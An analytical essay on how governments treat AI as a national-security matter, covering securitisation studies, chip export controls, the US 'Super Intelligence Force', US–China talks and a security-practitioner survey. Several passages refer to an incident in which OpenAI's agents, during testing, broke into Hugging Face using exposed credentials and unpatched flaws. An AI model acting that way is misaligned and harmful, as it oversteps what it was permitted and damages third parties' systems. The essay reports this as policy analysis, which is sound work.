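The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering quickly, whatever AI turns out to be capable of. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They would strengthen the defences of likely targets, protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because so much would then depend on those companies never making a mistake.

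The Hugging Face breach supports part of this. Some of the credentials the agents used were already exposed on the public internet, so ordinary security work could have made the attack harder. OpenAI also expects other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If it is right, rules for a handful of developers will not be enough, and hospitals and banks will need better defences with or without such rules. Stout similarly argues that defensive AI tools should spread widely and worries that central oversight would slow them down.

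Resilience is less convincing as a substitute for controls on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to be slow to adopt systems they can't rely on, but the July agents did their damage during testing, before any customer had adopted them. The agents also used unrepaired flaws in Hugging Face's software, and few organisations have its technical skill. If 950 of a thousand organisations repaired a flaw in time, hundreds of agents working at once could still attack all of the remaining fifty.

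## How AI came to be treated as a national security matter

On 4 October 2026, President Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. American officials had been calling AI a security matter for years, although the timing, less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, makes the decision look like a reaction to the break-in. Researchers have traced the longer history mainly through official language, which is easier to collect than evidence of what governments did.

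### Who described AI as a threat

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 statements and documents from American government bodies, technical experts and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation", "militarization" and "adversary", and recorded which codes appeared most often and which appeared together. Like Corry, they separated the language of threats, which points to an enemy, from the language of risks, which leads to precautions.

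Government bodies used both, depending largely on their responsibilities. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, about 20% of the codes concerned regulation and under 2% concerned military matters. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the shares were about 3% and 11%, and the commissioners mentioned China 696 times. In both documents, officials wanted to protect the nation, while most of the technical experts described a danger to all of humanity. One exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm and warned in a 2024 essay that rivals such as China threatened the United States and the "free world".

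Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute threat language to rivalry between states and to the habits of defence institutions. They attribute risk language to administrators who already have regulatory tools and fit new problems to them. They also suggest that the president's politics mattered, since most of the threat language came from Trump's first term and most of the risk language from Biden's, but call this inconclusive. The influence of a president's politics is hard to separate from the purpose of each document. A national security commission will write about military matters under any president, and one of the two texts with no security language was a speech at an event on sustainable development.

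Some of the sorting also depended on judgement. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat language because it concerns extinction and calls for urgent action, although it uses the word "risk" and names no enemy.

The study gives examples of the consequences but does not measure them. The Department of Homeland Security became more involved in AI, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed developing AI with general human-level abilities through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to handle AI as a risk within ordinary politics. They point out that Biden's requirement for developers to report their training and test results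 resembled routine rules for aircraft and medicines, so nobody needed to declare an emergency to justify it.

### What "safety" means in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Governments that use the same words about AI may mean different things by them. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. They looked for pairs of words that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. A score of 0 means that two words appear together only as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means that they always appear together.

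| Jurisdiction | Words most closely tied to "safety" (score) | Most influential terms in the network |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified body |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment |
| China | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) | Generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary to govern different things. In their reading, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to improve, and China treats it as a part of society's infrastructure that the state must keep stable.

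The scores only partly support this. In the Chinese texts, "stability" scores only slightly higher than "testing" and "rights", which both score 0.23. Guo and Zhang had also predicted that "society" would be close to "safety" in China, and "harm" and "bias" in the United States, but none of these words reached the top five. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the comparison is partly between a broad word and a narrow one. The European texts include the AI Act, a law about putting products on the market, in which certification terms are bound to be prominent.

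Different rules also don't prove that the objects being regulated are different, because two countries can regulate the same car, one for its brakes and the other for its exhaust. Still, the study is a useful warning to negotiators, who could agree to promote "AI safety" while having different duties in mind.

Counting words can't show what a government did, whether anyone accepted its claims or what officials wrote in secret. Biden's order of 30 October 2023 used mostly risk language, but thirteen days earlier his Commerce Department had taken the administration's most forceful action on AI by tightening controls on selling advanced AI chips to China.

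### Which measures came before the break-ins

The American security measures that bind private companies came before July 2026. The ones announced since then bind nobody outside government.

| Measure | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips | From October 2022 | Companies that sell chips |
| Britain renames its AI Safety Institute | February 2025 | Nobody |
| US "supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic | Early 2026 | Federal bodies and possibly their suppliers |
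| US–China AI dialogue | September 2026 | Nobody |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Nobody outside government |
| Justice Department task force | October 2026, announced in November | Federal prosecutors |

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. The first rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, soon offered Chinese customers a version with slower links, so in October 2023 the department rewrote the rule to cover that version. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that American policymakers often justify the controls by citing China's doctrine of "civil–military fusion", under which the state expects private companies to help modernise its army.

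Export licences are an ordinary legal tool. Earlier governments used them throughout the Cold War, and Congress authorised them in a 2018 law. The controls were unusually broad, restricting a commercial product for a whole country because some buyers might put it to military use. Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced a still broader licensing system, which would have covered chip sales to most of the world and the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration scrapped that plan in May.

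Trump also bargained over the chip controls. In August 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December he said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip for 25%. Governments rarely sell exemptions from measures they think essential to national survival. Officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, an argument that appeals to rivalry rather than to an emergency. According to Chatham House, Chinese leaders acknowledge that the controls have held back their AI industry, but the controls also pushed Chinese companies to make better chips, and experts disagree about whether the controls will work in the end.

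Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute was an ordinary administrative change. The government had founded the institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute and would concentrate on dangers such as cyber-attacks, weapons and crime, leaving aside bias and free speech. The institute stayed in the civilian science department and gained no new power over companies.

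The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months later but replaced it with "standards and innovation". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. So a government can drop "safety" either to stress security or to reject regulation that others defend on security grounds.

Of these measures, the label for Anthropic comes closest to an extraordinary one. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's contract talks with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Chatham House says could bar federal bodies and the companies that do business with them from working with it. Officials normally reserve such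 labels for foreign suppliers they suspect of spying or sabotage. The dispute was about limits on military use that the company wanted to keep, not about models escaping from tests.

### A task force under the intelligence chief

Trump called his new AI body the Super Intelligence Force because he wants officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that the force will coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead on AI, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. Its members include the vice president and the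 defence secretary.

Having a committee write a report is ordinary administration, even if an intelligence chief runs the committee. Clayton has compared the rules he expects to risk management at two financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the committee, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

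Under its reported charter, the Force will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. This item directly addresses the sort of failure that happened in July. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Under securitisation theory, leaders would be expected to bypass the legislature to do more than the law normally allows. Here, bypassing Congress limits the Force, because only Congress can create the reporting requirement.

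The Force followed the break-ins, but officials were already concerned about AI before then. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes a June order for the government to examine advanced models before release if their developers agreed. The law firm thought Trump was reacting to the models' hacking abilities, but it saw September's voluntary accord as a move towards lighter oversight.

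The change of vocabulary has even less force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that Trump's order of 29 September places no duties on private companies and changes no statute, though it gives his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. On 8 October Trump used the language of security, posting that the White House considers anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty. Anyone who repeats Guo and Zhang's study will now have to search American documents for both names.

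The Justice Department's task force began with a memorandum of 13 October. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its functions, including organising AI cases, stopping investigations from overlapping, recommending priorities and advising on legislation. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* adds that prosecutors should notify the task force before bringing AI-related charges if it asks them to, except in an emergency. The exception therefore loosens the new procedure in an emergency instead of granting extra powers.

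The task force took over the staff and open cases of an earlier one, which the department had announced on 9 January, six months before the break-ins. Trump had ordered the creation of the earlier task force mainly to challenge state AI laws in court. At least part of the new task force therefore began as an attempt to reduce regulation, though it seems to be a response to the dangers of AI.

The task force's stated targets don't fit the July incidents well either. In Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the attorney general, Todd Blanche, promises that the technology will not be "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", but nobody manipulated OpenAI's agents into attacking Hugging Face. Guidance that the Department of Justice (2026) announced later, on 3 December, is more relevant to developers. It is for prosecutors judging the compliance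 programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI, and they have used similar guidance for other companies for years. The new guidance may encourage developers to improve their controls, but only if they fear prosecution.

### A rival's lead or everyone's danger

Officials who call AI a security matter may mean that a rival state will get ahead, or that AI itself endangers everyone. The first claim is an argument for moving faster. In January 2026 the Pentagon stated in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system act as its developers intend. Most of the scientists in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells' sample made the second claim, which is an argument for restraint.

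A person can believe both claims and still not know which policy to choose. Suppose that losing the lead would do a country 1 unit of harm and an AI catastrophe would do it *C* units. Suppose also that if the country slows down alone, the chance that its rival takes the lead rises by 20 percentage points, while the chance of catastrophe falls by only 2 points because the rival carries on. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if 0.02*C* is more than 0.2, which means the catastrophe must be more than ten times as bad as losing the lead. Now suppose that both countries slow down, so that neither gains on the other, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 5 points. Slowing down is then worthwhile whatever the size of *C*, leaving aside the delay to AI's benefits.

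Two officials who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do because only one of them trusts the rival to slow down. An agreement with the rival would help only if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

Attempts to unite great powers against a threat to all humanity have often failed when those powers were rivals. Nathan Sears examined why in his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise his argument, great powers can reach a consensus when they see humanity as the thing in danger, but when they mainly fear each other, they put national power ahead of everyone's survival. Sears considers this the main reason past attempts failed. Buzan and Wæver suggest that humanity also lacks a clear outsider to define itself against, as a nation can.

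Early attempts to control the atomic bomb fit this argument. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control atomic energy, and told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The United States would not give up its bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. But rivals do sometimes cooperate. Both superpowers joined the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Neither expected a military advantage from those chemicals, and companies were developing substitutes. By contrast, both the United States and China expect AI to strengthen their armed forces.

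National measures can protect everyone even if the motive is rivalry. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes companies guard their models' weights so that China cannot copy them, which also keeps the weights from criminals. A state that screens orders for dangerous DNA protects its neighbours too. At the other extreme, they warn, a country that expected its rival to win the AI race might attack the rival's data centres. The effect of a security claim therefore depends on which danger officials have in mind and how they respond, and guarding models is much easier to defend than racing.

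The US–China dialogue is a modest test of whether the two states can act on a shared danger. On 25 September 2026, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. Talks between rivals are ordinary diplomacy, and the two countries had discussed AI before. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

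The incident channel was announced after the break-ins, but they may not have been the reason for it, since the summit also covered trade and other matters. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline doesn't require either side to trust the other or give anything up, which may be why rivals can agree on one. The two governments will still have to agree on what counts as an incident. If Guo and Zhang are right, Chinese officials may think first of harmful content, while American officials may think first of an unreliable system.

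### What security agencies could add, and what they could take away

Supporters of treating AI as a security matter can argue that security agencies already have money, secure facilities and staff who know how foreign spies work. A company can't easily tell whether a skilled foreign agency is trying to steal its model weights, but an intelligence agency may know. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think it is easier to start with one government's existing institutions than with a new international body.

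Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey for the Institute for Security and Technology drew responses from 111 people who do this work, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, so their answers can't be a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, which became public on 16 July.

Seventy-two percent of respondents put hostile use of AI by adversaries among their top three threats to national security. They also worried about AI itself. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, although the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Ninety-six percent wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56% supported a ban on AI that kills without human authorisation. When asked where defences against AI threats fell short, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose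 laws and regulations.

In the survey, 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure includes people whose estimate exactly matched their limit, so fewer than 61% may have thought the risk too high. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, not at random. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI until scientists agree it is safe, funded the work. The results can't represent the whole profession, but they show that some people in national security favour restraint. The Pentagon's January strategy shows that official policy can still favour speed.

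One drawback of treating AI as a national security matter is secrecy. The public knows how OpenAI's agents behaved because the company let METR's investigators read the agents' transcripts and publish their findings. If the same test had taken place in a classified programme, other developers might have had as little warning as the operators at Chernobyl. Secrecy is easier to justify for model weights and for instructions that would help an attacker than for accounts of how safeguards failed.

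Chatham House also points to a financial motive. AI companies have invested far more than they have earned back, and if commercial growth slows, they will have more reason to seek government support by presenting AI as a strategic necessity. Some may come to seem too important to fail. Governments and companies could then depend on each other so heavily that both feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful systems. This is a forecast based on incentives, and Chatham House notes that military sales are still too small to pay for the industry's spending. But it is a good reason to be sceptical when a company warns that a rival state will win unless the government buys more or regulates less.

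Third, treating AI as a security matter weakens public control, because voters and courts find it harder to challenge a decision when officials can say that the evidence is secret. Talk of threats can also make surveillance seem necessary. Even the least popular of the limits proposed in the survey, a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, had 52% support. The dispute with Anthropic was partly about the same limit, which suggests that surveillance divides security professionals from one another, as well as the government from its critics.

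### How far the nuclear comparison goes

People who want a Manhattan Project for AI are recommending a model in which the government owned the technology. In 1946 Congress could reserve bomb material for the government because the government had paid for nearly all of it. Today, private companies build the most capable AI. According to Chatham House, five large technology companies spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, about ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. A government that wanted similar control would have to take over or direct companies that already have customers, shareholders and offices abroad.

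If the Pentagon regulated AI companies, it would also be restraining its own suppliers. In December 2025 it launched a platform to give its 3 million staff access to AI models from several companies. It has good reason to want those models to be secure, but also to want them quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress eventually split the two jobs.

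A spy who steals the design of a nuclear bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. That makes guarding weights more valuable than keeping research ideas secret, especially since rival companies often have the same ideas at about the same time. Chips are the nearest equivalent to bomb material, because a developer needs huge numbers of them to train a leading model. But factories make millions of chips for ordinary customers, so inspectors would find them much harder to track than enriched uranium.

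Private ownership gives the public some protection it lacked in 1946, when no company could refuse the government a reactor or a bomb. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, and its refusal made the dispute public. But private ownership also leaves executives to make decisions that affect everyone's safety. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 without an order from any official, and said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards.
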